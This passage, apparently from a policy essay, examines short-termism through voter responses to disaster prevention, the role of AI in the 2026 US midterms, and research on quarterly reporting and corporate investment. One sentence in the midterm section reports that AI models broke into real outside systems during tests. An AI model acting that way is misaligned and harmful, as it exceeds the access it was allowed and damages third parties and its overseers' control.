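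Morvan and Paty (2023), in *Natural disasters and voter gratitude*, studied French towns whose mayors sought re-election between 2008 and 2020. Natural disasters reduced a mayor's chances of winning. Prevention plans protected the town's budget when disaster struck, but voters did not reward mayors for them.

The same voters did reward mayors for investing and for reducing the town's debt. Lower debt also benefits a town mainly in the future, so these voters rewarded at least some kinds of foresight. *Are natural disasters political events for municipalities?* (Morvan, 2025), a later paper by one of the two researchers, found that mayors lost less support after a disaster if the national government had officially declared one. A declaration entitles residents to insurance compensation, so visible help afterwards again mattered.

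### What people say they want

Election results show which spending won votes, but not which spending voters wanted. Gilens, Mendelberg and Short (2024) argue in *The Politics of Disaster Prevention*, a paper for the *Journal of Politics*, that earlier researchers confused the two. In 2021 they asked 2,932 American adults which kind of disaster spending the government should put first. Prevention, which included preparedness, got 69 percent and relief got 20 percent. Most Trump voters and most people who distrust the government also chose prevention.

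To check whether people say this only because prevention sounds sensible, Gilens and colleagues asked respondents for their thoughts on disaster spending before explaining the difference between prevention and relief. About 30 percent brought up prevention unprompted, and 33 percent brought up relief. The preference for prevention also held after respondents were given a list of arguments for relief, and a second survey in 2023, when Covid-19 had faded from the news, gave similar results.

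Respondents then rated imaginary governors seeking re-election. Some governors had raised taxes and cut other programmes to spend more on disasters, while others had refused to. Raising spending on prevention improved a governor's rating 3.3 times as much as raising spending on relief. The share of respondents who would "definitely" vote for the governor rose by 9.9 percentage points for prevention and 1.5 for relief.

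The comparison with real votes is much less convincing. Gilens and colleagues found 11 state referendums on disaster prevention at general elections between 1990 and 2022. Voters approved nine of them, or 82 percent, compared with 75 percent of comparable referendums on all subjects. One more defeat would have put the approval rate for prevention slightly below 75 percent. They also found only one opinion poll that they could check against a result. About 60 percent of likely Californian voters supported a 2006 flood-protection measure in the poll, and 64 percent voted for it a year after Katrina, which the measure's supporters mentioned on the ballot.

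Georgia Tech describes this as evidence that Americans vote for candidates who favour prevention, but referendums have no candidates and the governors were hypothetical. Unlike an ordinary election, a referendum also presents flood defences to every voter, who can judge them separately from the economy, immigration and the president's personality.

In *Ready When the Big One Comes?*, Bechtel and Mannino (2021) asked 2,618 Americans to divide $100 million between preparedness and relief. The median respondent gave preparedness 48 percent. Bechtel and Mannino stress that this is less than half, while Gilens and colleagues read it as a sign of strong support. The second reading seems fairer, because the federal government spent about thirty times as much on relief as on preparedness between 1985 and 2010, so the median respondent would have given preparedness roughly fifteen times its actual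 share.

Impatience explains little of that gap. The most patient respondents gave preparedness only about two percentage points more than the least patient. Living through a disaster also made no consistent difference, whether Bechtel and Mannino measured it by people's own accounts or by local records of damage and injuries.

Information had a larger effect. Respondents who read that better preparation could have cut the cost of Katrina from $100 billion to $7 billion gave preparedness about $5 million more than the others, who gave $44 million on average. That increase is modest given the size of the claimed savings, but it came from a few sentences in a survey.

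Politicians may also misjudge what voters want. Anderson, DeLeo and Taylor (2022), in *Legislators do not harness voter support for disaster preparedness*, surveyed the public and members of US state legislatures. The public cared equally about preparedness and relief. When respondents saw what their state spent, according to Gilens and colleagues, they wanted on average about six times as much for both. But legislators thought their constituents cared more about relief, and said they paid less attention to voters' wishes on preparedness.

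Legislators could misjudge what people want and still know what wins elections. If preparedness earns no votes, as Healy and Malhotra found, it makes sense for a legislator seeking re-election to concentrate on relief. Correcting legislators' beliefs about public opinion would then change little unless voters also learned who had paid for flood defences.

### Why popular prevention wins few votes

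An experiment in southern Malawi helps explain how prevention can be popular and still go unrewarded. For *Do Voters Prefer Relief over Preparedness?*, Hartmann (2023) interviewed 810 people in an area that floods almost every year, so few could doubt that preparation was necessary. Each person made six choices, each between two imaginary candidates for parliament. The descriptions varied at random in whether the candidate had worked hard on a disaster plan or neglected it, whether the plan had limited flood damage or failed, and whether he had attended meetings to coordinate relief, given money to the village or been convicted of corruption.

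Candidates gained more support for working on relief than for working on preparedness, but a plan that had limited the damage won about as much support as a donation to the village. The villagers valued successful prevention but apparently did not expect a politician's hard work to produce it. Those who happened to see more successful plans during the experiment gave later candidates more credit for working on preparedness. This last piece of evidence is weak because few people saw many such plans.

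Hartmann points out that low expectations can be self-fulfilling. If voters assume that plans will fail, politicians have little reason to make good ones, and voters never see a plan succeed.

Corruption is another possible reason for distrust. In a model by the political scientists Sean Gailmard and John Patty, voters treat prevention spending as a bad sign because a dishonest politician could profit from projects that nobody needs. Hartmann found no evidence that this explained the villagers' choices. The Americans in Gilens and colleagues' survey also considered the risk of misspent money a weaker reason to favour relief than several others.

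Lack of information probably explains much of the conflict between survey and election results. Gilens and colleagues told respondents whether each governor had raised spending on prevention or relief, but the voters in Healy and Malhotra's data had to learn this from news media that mostly cover the damage a disaster is doing now. Disaster victims also demand help loudly, while the many people a levee protects have little reason to contact their representative about it.

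Public attention fades quickly too. In late 2006, 30 percent of New Orleans residents named repairing the levees, pumps and floodwalls as one of the top two priorities for rebuilding. By mid-2008, only 2 percent of the city's voters ranked hurricane protection as their top concern. The difference in wording explains part of the fall, but probably not most of it.

Better publicity would probably help less than the survey of imaginary governors suggests. Those governors had no party, no opponent and no record on anything except disasters. A real governor who raised taxes for flood defences would face an opponent who criticised the tax increase.

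Most of these obstacles are larger for AI. The next storm can show that a flood plan works, as happened with the plans in Hartmann's experiment, but a safety test that stops an AI catastrophe leaves no visible sign of what it prevented. Anderson and colleagues found that information about past losses can increase support for preparedness, but an unprecedented danger has no past losses to cite.

Fear, rather than experience, can sometimes lead governments to invest in prevention. After the attacks of September 11, 2001, the US government invested heavily in airport security. Healy and Malhotra suggest that it may have spent too much, because passengers see the checks every time they fly. If AI became an important election issue, politicians might likewise prefer precautions that voters can see over ones that reduce the risk most.

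### Governments without competitive elections

All the voting evidence comes from democracies, so it does not show that autocracies prepare better for disasters. In theory, a dictator who expects to rule for another twenty years has a selfish reason to worry about a disaster fifteen years away, and can impose burdens that voters would reject. But many dictators cannot count on ruling that long. One who fears a coup may plan less far ahead than a president with a fixed term, and has more to lose by leaving office.

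Prevention is also hard to see in countries without elections. A provincial official who wants a promotion gets no more credit for preventing a flood than an elected mayor does. He also has a strong reason to hide bad news from his superiors, and there is no free press or opposition party to expose him. During China's famine of 1959–61, local officials reported inflated harvests while tens of millions of people starved. Before the Chernobyl accident in 1986, Soviet specialists knew of a dangerous flaw in the reactor's design, but the plant's operators did not.

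The economist Amartya Sen observed that no functioning democracy with a free press has suffered a major famine. Starving people are hard to ignore, and governments that ignore them lose elections. Sen also noted that democratic India did much less about everyday malnutrition, which causes deaths that are harder to notice. Democracies may therefore be good at preventing disasters that give visible warning but much worse at preventing those that do not.

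For AI, whether leaders hear warnings may matter more than how long their terms last. A government that plans decades ahead can still act too late if engineers are afraid to report that a system has behaved dangerously.

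## How have elections shaped AI policy?

Most Americans want stricter rules for AI, but very few choose a candidate for that reason. Politicians have responded mainly to the effects of AI that people notice in daily life, such as higher electricity bills, job losses and children's use of chatbots. Policy on catastrophic risk has also changed, though the clearest steps before the November 2026 midterm elections came from a few state legislatures and from the president using his own powers. Short terms of office explain little of the delay in addressing this risk, because some forecasters now expect the danger to arrive before the next presidential election.

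### What voters want and what decides their vote

Fear of AI is widespread in the United States. *Trump’s AI stance is politically toxic* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) cites a September poll in which 63 percent saw at least a moderate risk that AI "will destroy humanity". The same share of Trump and Harris voters, 17 percent, called this almost certain. UA.News' *AI groups spent $15 million on US congressional elections* reports a CNBC survey in which 52 percent of registered voters wanted companies to pause advanced AI until Congress passes rules, and 32 percent wanted development to continue.

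In polls about what decides people's votes, however, few people choose AI. *Was this the AI election?* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) reports that in an October New York Times/Siena poll, fewer than 0.5 percent of voters named AI or data centres (the warehouses of computers that run AI) as their most important issue, while 22 percent named the economy. In a Reuters/Ipsos poll that month, 3 percent picked AI as the country's most important problem.

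An NBC exit poll seems to contradict this, but the open question is the better guide to what would make someone switch parties. Nazzaro and Frazin's *Voters fiercely reject data centers* reports that 23 percent of voters in the exit poll called data centres "crucial" to their vote for Congress and another 33 percent called them a "major" factor. Other reports of the same poll describe the question as covering AI and data centres together. A voter can call half a dozen issues major, and people tend to rate an issue highly when a pollster asks about it by name.

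Taken together, the polls suggest that fewer than one in thirty people who think AI will almost certainly destroy humanity made AI their top issue. The rest may have been expressing unease rather than making a forecast, or they may have seen no candidate who would do anything about the risk.

A small group of voters can still influence elections if they vote on a single issue. Brad Carson, who leads a network of campaign groups that favour regulation, describes politics as building coalitions from minorities of voters with intense views. Gun control and abortion have worked this way in American elections, although neither is usually among most voters' top five issues.

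### From deregulation to early access

In 2023, AI companies insisted that they worried about safety and welcomed regulation. By 2025, according to AI Now Institute's *Recasting regulation as a barrier to innovation*, they had changed their position, and the new Trump administration presented regulation chiefly as an obstacle to innovation. That May, the industry used its influence with the administration to promote a clause in the budget bill that would have stopped states from enforcing their own AI laws for ten years.

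The Senate removed the clause by 99 votes to 1, as ynet's *תבוסה לענקיות ה-AI* (2026), an Israeli report based on Politico's coverage, recounts. The lopsided vote hides how close the clause came to surviving. Senator Marsha Blackburn had announced a compromise with Senator Ted Cruz and abandoned it less than 24 hours later, according to Transformer's *Who really won the moratorium fight?*

Opposing the AI industry was already winning votes by November 2025. Weigel (2025) found that Democrats won that month's state and local elections wherever they campaigned for limits on AI (*Trump's AI agenda sails toward an iceberg of bipartisan populist fury*). Several of them wanted data centre owners to pay more for their electricity. The White House kept pushing to stop state regulation, and Trump's adviser David Sacks warned that a reversal of AI investment could cause a recession.

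The administration then intervened in the release of AI models, which a purely electoral account would not predict. In June 2026 Trump signed an executive order on AI (covered in Transformer's *The best AI bill yet may not get far*). Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (2026) describes the order as a voluntary framework that gives the government access to top models up to 30 days before release. The order disclaims any licensing requirement. Yet on June 12 the Commerce Department used export controls to make Anthropic, one of the leading AI companies, withdraw its two most advanced models, which did not return until July 1. OpenAI also limited the first release of a model at the government's request.

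A government hostile to regulation delayed frontier models for almost three weeks, five months before an election. It needed no new law, and no group of voters had asked for early access to models. This is some evidence that officials will act on a danger without electoral pressure if they already have the power. It is weaker evidence that such a policy will last, since the next president can revoke an executive order.

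### Which dangers won attention

Democrats won at least 256 of the 435 House seats and 55 of the 100 Senate seats in November 2026. The law firm WilmerHale's *The 2026 Midterms and AI* (2026) calls AI a newly prominent issue and reports that candidates of both parties campaigned on worries about job losses, utility bills that people blame on data centres, and children's use of chatbots.

According to ynet, no Democratic advertisement mentioned data centres between 2020 and 2024, but 659 did in this election cycle. The campaign group Tech Oversight found advertisements about the technology industry in 136 races for Congress and governorships. Most of them connected the industry with the cost of living or with corruption, according to the group's *The AI Election* (2026). Its claim that these messages win elections deserves caution because the group wants Democrats to keep campaigning on the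 subject, but its description of their content fits the other accounts.

A data centre is easy to campaign against because people can see it, hear it and blame it for their electricity bill. Voters decided 41 local measures on restricting data centres, and the industry lost all but one, according to The Free Press Journal's *How Backlash Against AI Data Centers Has Swayed The US Midterm Elections*. But Cato Institute's *Three Things the Midterm Election Tells Us About AI* notes that 21 of the successful measures were in Ohio and that some only changed zoning or approval rules.

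These votes may slow AI development without making it safer. *What the blue tsunami means for AI policy* (Hashim, 2026) cites a Goldman Sachs warning that temporary bans could affect about 45 percent of the planned growth in US data centre capacity. But companies can build in other states or abroad, and a shortage of computers does not require anyone to test a model before releasing it.

Extinction did appear in the campaign. One advertisement in Montana featured the safety researcher Paul Christiano warning of it, and Senator Jon Ossoff of Georgia mentioned it in his victory speech. Several events had made the subject harder to dismiss. Anthropic disclosed in *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) that its models had broken into real outside systems during tests. In September one of its researchers resigned, saying that colleagues believed AI "could kill us all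 by the end of the decade", and Democrats demanded new rules within days, according to The New Republic's *Dems Want to Regulate AI. But Will AI Money Divide Them?*

The incidents seem to have changed politicians' demands more than voters' priorities. The New York Times poll that put AI below 0.5 percent came out in late October, after the incidents. Meanwhile, leading House Democrats asked five frontier AI companies to report safety incidents to Congress within 48 hours. National Law Review's *Blue Wave, New AI Rules?* reports that Maria Cantwell, who is in line to chair the Senate committee responsible for technology, proposed enforceable standards and independent audits before release. These measures target the models themselves, and hardly any voters had made them a condition of their support.

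### What the campaign money bought

Two networks of super PACs, which can spend unlimited sums on elections, fought over AI regulation. Leading the Future wanted light federal rules that would override state laws. Its donors included the venture capitalist Marc Andreessen and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman. Carson's Public First wanted stricter rules, and Anthropic gave it $40 million. Smaller groups also campaigned for regulation.

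Gage (2026), in *The AI Factions*, adds up spending from federal filings, and NDTV Profit's *AI Safety Advocates Make Gains After $110 Million Midterm Fight* gives totals for the two main networks:

| | For lighter regulation | For stricter regulation |
|---|---|---|
| All AI super PACs, federal filings to 6 November | $27.9 million | $44.4 million |
| Main network's total spending | Leading the Future, at least $54 million | Public First, more than $63 million |
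| Candidates for Congress whom the main network backed | 48 | 17 |
| Of these, elected | 41, with two races undecided | 10 |

The totals in the second row are larger partly because federal filings leave out state contests, such as the Florida governor's race, where Leading the Future spent over $2 million.

Leading the Future had an 85 percent success rate and Public First had 59 percent, but the comparison is not very informative because Leading the Future spread its money widely and backed many candidates in safe seats. Groups on the other side boasted that all 11 candidates they had targeted for defeat lost. That record is no more informative, because Democrats won almost everywhere and six of the 11 were chosen by Tomorrow Together, which *Democratic political group launches new push to shape AI agenda* (Associated Press, 2026) describes as a Democratic organisation. *Dems made Big Tech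 a foil* (Miller, Dahlkamp and Wendler, 2026) reports that both main networks also largely stayed out of the general election. About three-quarters of the AI groups' money went to primaries, in which each party chooses its candidates.

The most expensive primary was in New York. Alex Bores had written the state's RAISE Act, which requires frontier AI companies to publish their safety protocols and disclose breaches. Leading the Future spent about $8 million against him, and Public First spent $15 million for him. Bores lost to Micah Lasher, 39 percent to 35. Lasher later endorsed "aggressive federal regulation" of AI companies, so the industry still faced a nominee who favored regulation.

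Money may have worked better as a threat, since a legislator who has seen $8 million spent against a colleague might drop a bill without any further spending. If so, the threat had weakened by autumn. *Leading the Future stumbles as pro-safety PACs gain ground* (Hashim and Irwin, 2026) reports that the network received no new donations in the third quarter and that Brockman had withdrawn a planned $25 million after OpenAI's staff protested. The network even spent $200,000 on a co-sponsor of the AI Kill Switch Act.

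None of this shows that AI decided the election. Hashim thinks it decided only some local races and ballot measures. The Texas result shows why AI's effect is hard to judge. Governor Greg Abbott had promised to make the state the "epicenter of AI development", then announced that it would stop issuing permits for data centres, and still lost. Voters may have distrusted his late reversal or voted on other issues.

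### When the danger falls within one term

Several prominent forecasters no longer share the usual assumption in arguments about elections, that an AI disaster would come after today's politicians have left office. Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) quotes Daniel Kokotajlo, who leads the forecasting group AI Futures Project, as expecting AI to start rapidly improving itself in 2027. Christiano, who sits on OpenAI's board, sees a "reasonable chance" of a disaster within six months that kills very large numbers of people or overthrows the government. He is an outlier even among people who fear extreme risks from AI, most of whom think such a disaster is more likely a few years away.

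Trump's term and the terms of the newly elected House members all end in January 2029, so a politician who believed these forecasts would have a selfish reason to act.

In the worked example at the start, delay meant a loss of 10 units, and a 0.5 percent share of a harm ten years away was worth only 1.9. If the harm is 18 months away, that share is worth 4.3, which is still too little to make delay worthwhile. A 2 percent share rises from 7.7 to 17.3, which is enough. Forecasts that the harm will come sooner should therefore lead politicians to act if they believe the forecasts and expect to bear a sizeable share of the harm. If politicians still do not act, the cause must be something other than a short horizon.

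Short forecasts also create an electoral problem that a warning about 2050 does not. If a president slows AI in 2027 because experts fear a catastrophe that year, and none comes, voters will know by the 2028 election and may punish the president for the precaution, as voters do in Fishman and Klunover's model.

The benefits of AI also arrive within the same term of office. California's governor, Gavin Newsom, had long resisted tough AI regulation but published a lengthy report in favour of it in late 2026. Walters (2026) points out in *AI fears, profits play yin-yang roles in CA* that the state's budget nevertheless depends on taxing people who have grown rich from AI shares. The legislature's budget analyst warned that a collapse of the AI boom would cause severe shortfalls. A slowdown would certainly hurt the next budget, but the catastrophe it might prevent may never happen.

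### Disbelief, lobbying and slow procedure

Disbelief is the simplest alternative explanation. Hyperdimensional's *How I Approach AI Policy* divides people who work on AI policy into those who expect AI to do all human intellectual work soon and those who think this impossible or refuse to take it seriously. The second group includes people on the left as well as in the White House. *AI Safety Needs More Evidence and Less Fruitcake Speculation* (Cooper, 2026), a column in the progressive magazine The American Prospect, dismisses warnings about AI as imaginary stories that "strange nerds" spread online. When the heads of the major AI companies called for a slowdown in September, Trump described the opposition to AI as a "SICK conspiracy" that pleased only China.

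Better evidence might persuade some of these people, but companies have commercial reasons to withhold it. In November the research group METR reported that AI development at Anthropic was going very roughly twice as fast as in previous years, mostly because AI models were helping. Anthropic removed the most important data from the published report, so a senator who doubts the conclusion cannot check it. Anthropic's co-founder Sam McCandlish said the data could have helped competitors.

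Lobbying by AI companies has grown. Transformer's *The AI midterms have already begun* reports that in the third quarter of 2025 Meta spent $5.8 million on lobbying and Nvidia, which makes AI chips, spent $1.9 million, up from $80,000 a year earlier. Anthropic and OpenAI spent about $1 million each, a record for both. But the Senate voted almost unanimously against the industry on state laws. The industry probably has the most influence when it only has to block something, or when the public is not paying attention.

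American procedure makes it easy to block a bill. A bill must pass both houses, and most need 60 votes in the Senate, so 55 Democrats would need five Republican votes. The president can then veto it. Hashim expects a strong law on frontier AI in the first months of 2027, with mandatory testing and approval of the most powerful models. National Law Review is more doubtful, saying that many proposals may not become law before the 2028 election because Democrats disagree about licensing, liability and taxes. Those divisions may grow. *Will Democrats splinter on AI?* (Irwin, Hashim and Ford, 2026) argues that the party needs AI laws whose effects voters can feel in their daily lives by 2028, and voters would not feel the effect of a safety test that works.

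The president's disbelief best explains his refusal in September, and Congress has not acted despite broad public support, most likely because of its procedures. Longer terms for politicians would do little to change either the disbelief or the procedures.

The European Union has delayed AI rules under different political conditions from those in the United States. Its AI Act came without American-style campaign spending, and arguments over how to implement it were under way by July 2025. That November, the European Commission's Digital Omnibus proposed postponing the rules for high-risk uses, such as software that screens job applicants, from August 2026 to as late as December 2027. The Commission said the technical standards companies needed were not ready, and it presented the change as part of a wider effort to reduce burdens on business. Commissioners do not stand for election, and the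 next European Parliament election was not due until 2029. The proposal kept the Act's separate duties for the most capable general-purpose models, so the delay mainly affected rules on the kind of everyday harms that American voters had pushed up the agenda.

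## Does quarterly reporting make companies short-sighted?

Companies listed on a US stock exchange report their profits every three months, a much shorter deadline than politicians face. Many critics think this leads executives to neglect anything that pays off later. In economic theory, that could happen even if investors are perfectly rational, and most finance chiefs in a well-known survey said they would give up some long-term value to make their profits look steadier. It is much less certain that companies invest less as a result, or that reporting twice a year would help.

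### How rational investors can cause the problem

Economists used to have a simple reason for doubting that quarterly reporting makes companies short-sighted. Suppose a chief executive raises this year's profit by cancelling a project that would have earned more later. Investors who understand the business will realise that the company is now worth less, and its share price will fall. An executive who cares about the share price therefore has no reason to cancel the project. The economist Michael Jensen argued in 1986 that short-sightedness arises when managers own too few shares or misunderstand what determines share prices.

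Stein (1989), in *Efficient Capital Markets, Inefficient Firms*, showed that this reasoning fails if investors cannot see everything a company spends. Investors can easily see a new factory, but extra customer service staff look like higher running costs in the accounts, and low prices meant to win loyal customers look like weak sales. Careful safety work could have the same problem, because outsiders see its cost but cannot easily judge what it achieved.

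Suppose a company earns $100 million a year and pays all of it to its shareholders. Investors want a 10 percent return, so they value the company at $1 billion. The chief executive owns 1 percent of the shares and will soon sell a twentieth of her holding. She can cut $10 million from customer service without anyone outside the company noticing, but it would then earn $13 million less next year. The spending is worthwhile because it returns 30 percent, well above the 10 percent investors want.

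If she skips it, profit rises to $110 million. Investors cannot tell whether the extra $10 million is luck or a lasting improvement, so they raise their forecast for every future year by half of it, or $5 million. That adds $50 million to the company's value. She comes out ahead:

| Effect on the chief executive | Amount |
|---|---|
| Her 1% of the extra $10 million paid out now | +$100,000 |
| Higher price for the shares she sells | +$25,000 |
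| Next year's loss on the shares she keeps, discounted at 10% | −$112,300 |
| Total | +$12,700 |

If she planned to keep all her shares, she would lose about $18,000 by skipping the service, so she would pay for it.

Rational investors can work this out, and they come to expect it. In a normal year the company then saves $10 million by skipping the service, loses $13 million because it skipped it last year, and reports $97 million. Investors correctly value it at $970 million, which is still $30 million less than it could be worth.

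The chief executive can't solve this problem just by behaving well. In the first year that she pays for the service again, the company still suffers from last year's cut and reports only $87 million. Investors who expected her to cut the service again conclude that the business has weakened, and they value it at $50 million less. Stein compares this to the prisoner's dilemma, the standard example of a collective action problem. Managers and investors would both do better if managers were honest and investors trusted them, but once investors trust a manager, she gains by inflating profits.

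The general result is a formula for the lowest return at which a manager will approve spending that investors cannot see. Let r be the return investors want, s the fraction of her shares she will soon sell, and w the fraction of any surprise in this year's profit that investors expect to last. The lowest acceptable return is

(1 + r) / (1 − s) × (1 + sw / r) − 1.

With r at 10 percent, the formula gives these results:

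| Fraction of shares she will sell | Lowest return if w is 10% | Lowest return if w is 50% |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 10% | 10% |
| 5% | 22% | 45% |
| 10% | 34% | 83% |

These returns are too high to take literally. The manager in the model acts as if she will never sell the shares she keeps, so she does not care that next year's weaker profit will also lower next year's share price. A real manager probably would care. The model is more useful for showing that the pressure is worst when managers depend heavily on today's share price and when today's profit is a good guide to future profits. A manager who doesn't plan to sell may still depend on today's price, for instance because a takeover could force her to sell or because the company needs to raise money by issuing new shares.

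Stein also describes a real company whose behaviour fits the theory. In 1980 the chip maker Analog Devices set up a subsidiary to invest in small technology companies, whose losses did not at first appear in Analog's profit figures. A change in accounting rules in 1985 forced Analog to include them. Its yearly investment in such companies fell from $9.7 million in 1984 to $4.5 million in 1986, while its own research budget kept growing. The rule changed how the investments looked in the accounts, not how much they were likely to earn. Still, this is one company, and it may have had other reasons to cut back.

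### What finance chiefs admit

Graham, Harvey and Rajgopal (2005), in *The economic implications of corporate financial reporting*, surveyed financial executives at 401 companies and interviewed 20 in depth. They asked what the company would do if, near the end of a quarter, it looked likely to miss a profit target. Eighty percent of executives said they would cut spending on areas such as research, advertising and maintenance, and 55 percent said they would delay a new project even if that meant a small loss of value. Only 8 percent said they would change their accounting assumptions. The Enron and WorldCom scandals were recent, and one finance chief pointed out that auditors can challenge a company's accounting but not its ordinary business decisions.

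Another question described a project with a 16 percent return at a company that pays 12 percent a year for its capital, so the project is worthwhile. It would reduce this quarter's earnings by 10 cents a share. Analysts who publish forecasts for investors expect earnings of $1.90 a share.

| Earnings per share without the project | Earnings per share with it | Average chance of going ahead |
|---|---|---|
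| $2.00 | $1.90 | 80% |
| $1.90 | $1.80 | 59% |
| $1.80 | $1.70 | 55% |
| $1.40 | $1.30 | 52% |

The project is equally good in every row, so an executive who cared only about long-run value would give the same answer each time. But the chance of going ahead falls by 21 percentage points when the project makes the company miss the forecast. The last row is puzzling because a company that is already 50 cents short will miss the forecast anyway. Graham and colleagues had expected more executives to go ahead in that case.

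The survey also suggests why missing a target by a cent or two can hurt a share price so badly. Investors assume that almost any company can find an extra cent, so they conclude that one that misses has a hidden problem. This closely resembles Stein's trap, since a company that refuses to stretch its profits looks weaker than it is. Rajgopal said that finance chiefs dislike the system but are "forced to play the game or risk losing their jobs", according to *Three of Four Financial Executives Willing to Sacrifice Shareholder Value*, from Duke's Fuqua School of Business.

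In the survey, 78 percent of executives said they would sacrifice value for smoother profits, but this includes those who would sacrifice only a little. About one in ten of those approached responded, and executives who resent the pressure may have been more likely to take part. Executives may also act differently in a real quarter than they say they would in a hypothetical one.

The stock market may not be the main source of the pressure. Graham and colleagues received responses from 46 executives at private companies, whose shares do not trade on an exchange, and 59 percent said they would also delay a worthwhile project to meet a target. One private company that relied on bank loans smoothed its profits to avoid worrying the bank.

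### Do listed companies invest less?

To measure how much investment is lost, researchers need to compare listed companies with similar ones that face less pressure. In *Corporate Investment and Stock Market Listing*, Asker, Farre-Mensa and Ljungqvist (2014) used private companies, whose owners often run the business themselves and cannot easily sell their shares. They compared companies of similar size in the same industry, using records for about 99,000 private US companies and 4,400 listed ones from 2001 to 2011.

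Private companies invested substantially more than listed companies, and their investment responded about four times as strongly when their opportunities improved. This is surprising because listed companies can usually raise money more cheaply.

Asker and colleagues then checked whether pressure from share prices could explain the difference. Where share prices did not react to news about profits, listed and private companies responded equally to new opportunities. The more strongly prices reacted, the less listed companies responded to opportunities, while private companies' responses did not change. General laziness among managers of listed companies would not obviously produce that pattern. The researchers also followed companies that joined the stock market without raising new money, so that only their ownership changed. These companies became less responsive after listing.

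Most listed companies are far larger than most private ones, so the matched comparison is between small listed companies and large private ones. The result seems to hold for most larger listed companies too, but the biggest tenth responded much more strongly to opportunities than the rest, so the result is weak evidence about the very largest technology companies.

US tax records point the other way. *Investment differences between public and private firms* (Feldman, Kawano and colleagues, 2021) found that listed and private companies invested about equally in physical assets such as buildings and machines. Relative to their assets, listed companies spent roughly 50 percent more on research and development than similar private ones. An earlier version, *The Long and Short of It* (Feldman, Kawano and colleagues, 2018), found that companies shifted their investment towards research after joining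 the stock market and cut research spending when they left. Some companies may list because they are about to expand their research, so the timing does not prove that listing causes the change.

The tax records are probably better evidence of how much companies invest overall, because they represent all US corporations, whereas Asker and colleagues used a database that accounting firms fill with their clients' figures. If listed companies do more research, the stock market is unlikely to be making companies neglect the future in general. But Stein's theory concerns spending that investors cannot see, and accounts usually show research spending separately. Stein acknowledged that ordinary accounting data can hardly test whether companies cut this hidden spending. The tax evidence therefore doesn't refute his theory, but nobody knows how large the problem is, for the same reason.

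Even a small effect could matter if it slowed innovation across a whole economy. Stephen Terry's 2023 study in the journal *Econometrica* found that companies that only just met analysts' forecasts had slower growth in research spending. In his model, profit targets also help by stopping managers from wasting shareholders' money, but he estimated that the targets still slow economic growth by a small fraction of a percentage point a year.

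### Would fewer reports help?

In Stein's model, a manager inflates profits because she cares about the current share price, and she could do this even if she reported only once a year. Moving from quarterly to half-yearly reports would give her two fewer chances a year to inflate profits, but she would still care about the share price. The effect of reporting frequency on short-sightedness therefore needs separate evidence.

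Kraft, Vashishtha and Venkatachalam (2018) studied the years from 1950 to 1970, when US companies moved from yearly to half-yearly and then quarterly reports. Investment fell considerably at companies that began reporting more often, compared with companies whose reporting schedule had not changed at the time. More recently, Britain introduced a form of quarterly reporting in 2007 and dropped the requirement in 2014. Nallareddy, Pozen and Rajgopal found little effect on investment either time. Rajgopal had also helped run the survey of finance chiefs, so he was unlikely to dismiss the complaint.

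The British result is probably the better guide to what a change would do now, because investors today get news about companies from many sources besides official reports. It is an imperfect guide because the British reports could be brief descriptions without full accounts, and most companies kept publishing them after 2014.

The United States, which has required quarterly reports since 1970, may soon provide another test. Its markets regulator, the SEC (2026), proposed on May 5 to let listed companies file one half-yearly report instead of three quarterly ones, in addition to their annual report. Companies would choose once a year, and those that chose half-yearly reports could still publish quarterly results, according to Mondaq's *Form 10-Q May Become Optional*.

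In *Statement by Chair Atkins on Proposing Release for Semiannual Reporting*, Atkins argues for the change mainly on grounds of flexibility, lower costs and the hope that more companies will go public, rather than encouraging companies to plan further ahead. US exchanges now list about 4,700 companies, down from about 7,800 in 1997.

Professional bodies for investment advisers and analysts oppose the plan. They warn that it would widen gaps in what investors know and raise costs for advisers and their clients (Almazora, 2026, *SEC's quarterly reporting retreat meets an investor revolt*). According to Keep It Quarterly's campaign page, *200,000 Said No. The SEC Chairman Calls It a 'Misunderstanding.'* (2026), the plan drew more than 200,000 public comments, 99 percent of them opposed. Campaigners urged people to write in, so the percentage is a poor guide to what investors in general think.

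The rule was still only a proposal in late November 2026. In *The SEC's Public Company Agenda* (2026), A&O Shearman expects final versions of the SEC's proposed rules in early 2027 but doubts that they will all survive a change of president. On November 3, the US audit regulator proposed a change that could make it easier for companies that report half-yearly to raise money, according to *PCAOB Floats Change That Could Aid Semiannual Reporting* (Corso, 2026).

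The rule may have the least effect on the companies that matter most. National Law Review's *SEC Proposes Optional Semi-Annual Reporting Regime* predicts that the largest companies will be slow to switch because their investors, lenders and analysts expect quarterly figures. Companies also create some of the pressure themselves. In the survey of finance chiefs, 81 percent gave analysts some guidance about future profits, and several called it a "necessary evil". A company that filed two reports a year but still gave quarterly forecasts would have almost as many targets to meet as it does now.

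### Share prices can look decades ahead

The economist Steven Kaplan argues that high valuations for companies whose profits lie far in the future contradict the charge of short-termism. If investors cared only about the next quarter, a company with no profits would be nearly worthless.

Even an owner who is about to sell has a reason to think ahead. A farmer who will retire next year could exhaust the soil in the final season, but the farm would then sell for less. Similarly, according to *Shareholder Trading Practices and Corporate Investment Horizons*, a trader can profit from a company's long-term investment before it pays off, because the share price can rise as soon as other investors recognise the investment's value.

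Distant profits can make up most of a share's value. Suppose a company's payments to shareholders grow by 5 percent a year, and investors want an 8 percent return. Then about 75 percent of the company's value comes from payments more than ten years away, and 43 percent from payments more than thirty years away.

Past experience is also a reason to be cautious about the charge of short-sightedness. Stein cites a 1980s survey in which American executives ranked a rising share price second among nine goals, while Japanese executives ranked it last. Many people at the time thought this gave Japan an advantage. Japan then had three decades of slow growth, and few people would now use it as a model of successful long-term thinking.

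Stein's answer to the point about valuations was that a start-up's current losses reveal little about its eventual profits, so its managers gain little by making the losses look smaller. In his view, the pressure begins when a company has profits that investors can use to make forecasts. One money manager told him that analysts joked, "We don't worry about current earnings—until they turn positive." The finance chiefs' answers do not fit this well. Of those at unprofitable companies, 71 percent would delay a worthwhile project to meet a target, compared with 51 percent at profitable ones. Some of the unprofitable companies may have been established businesses in a bad year, however, rather than start-ups. Kaplan's argument is convincing evidence that investors can be patient, but the managers of the companies they invest in may still be short-sighted.

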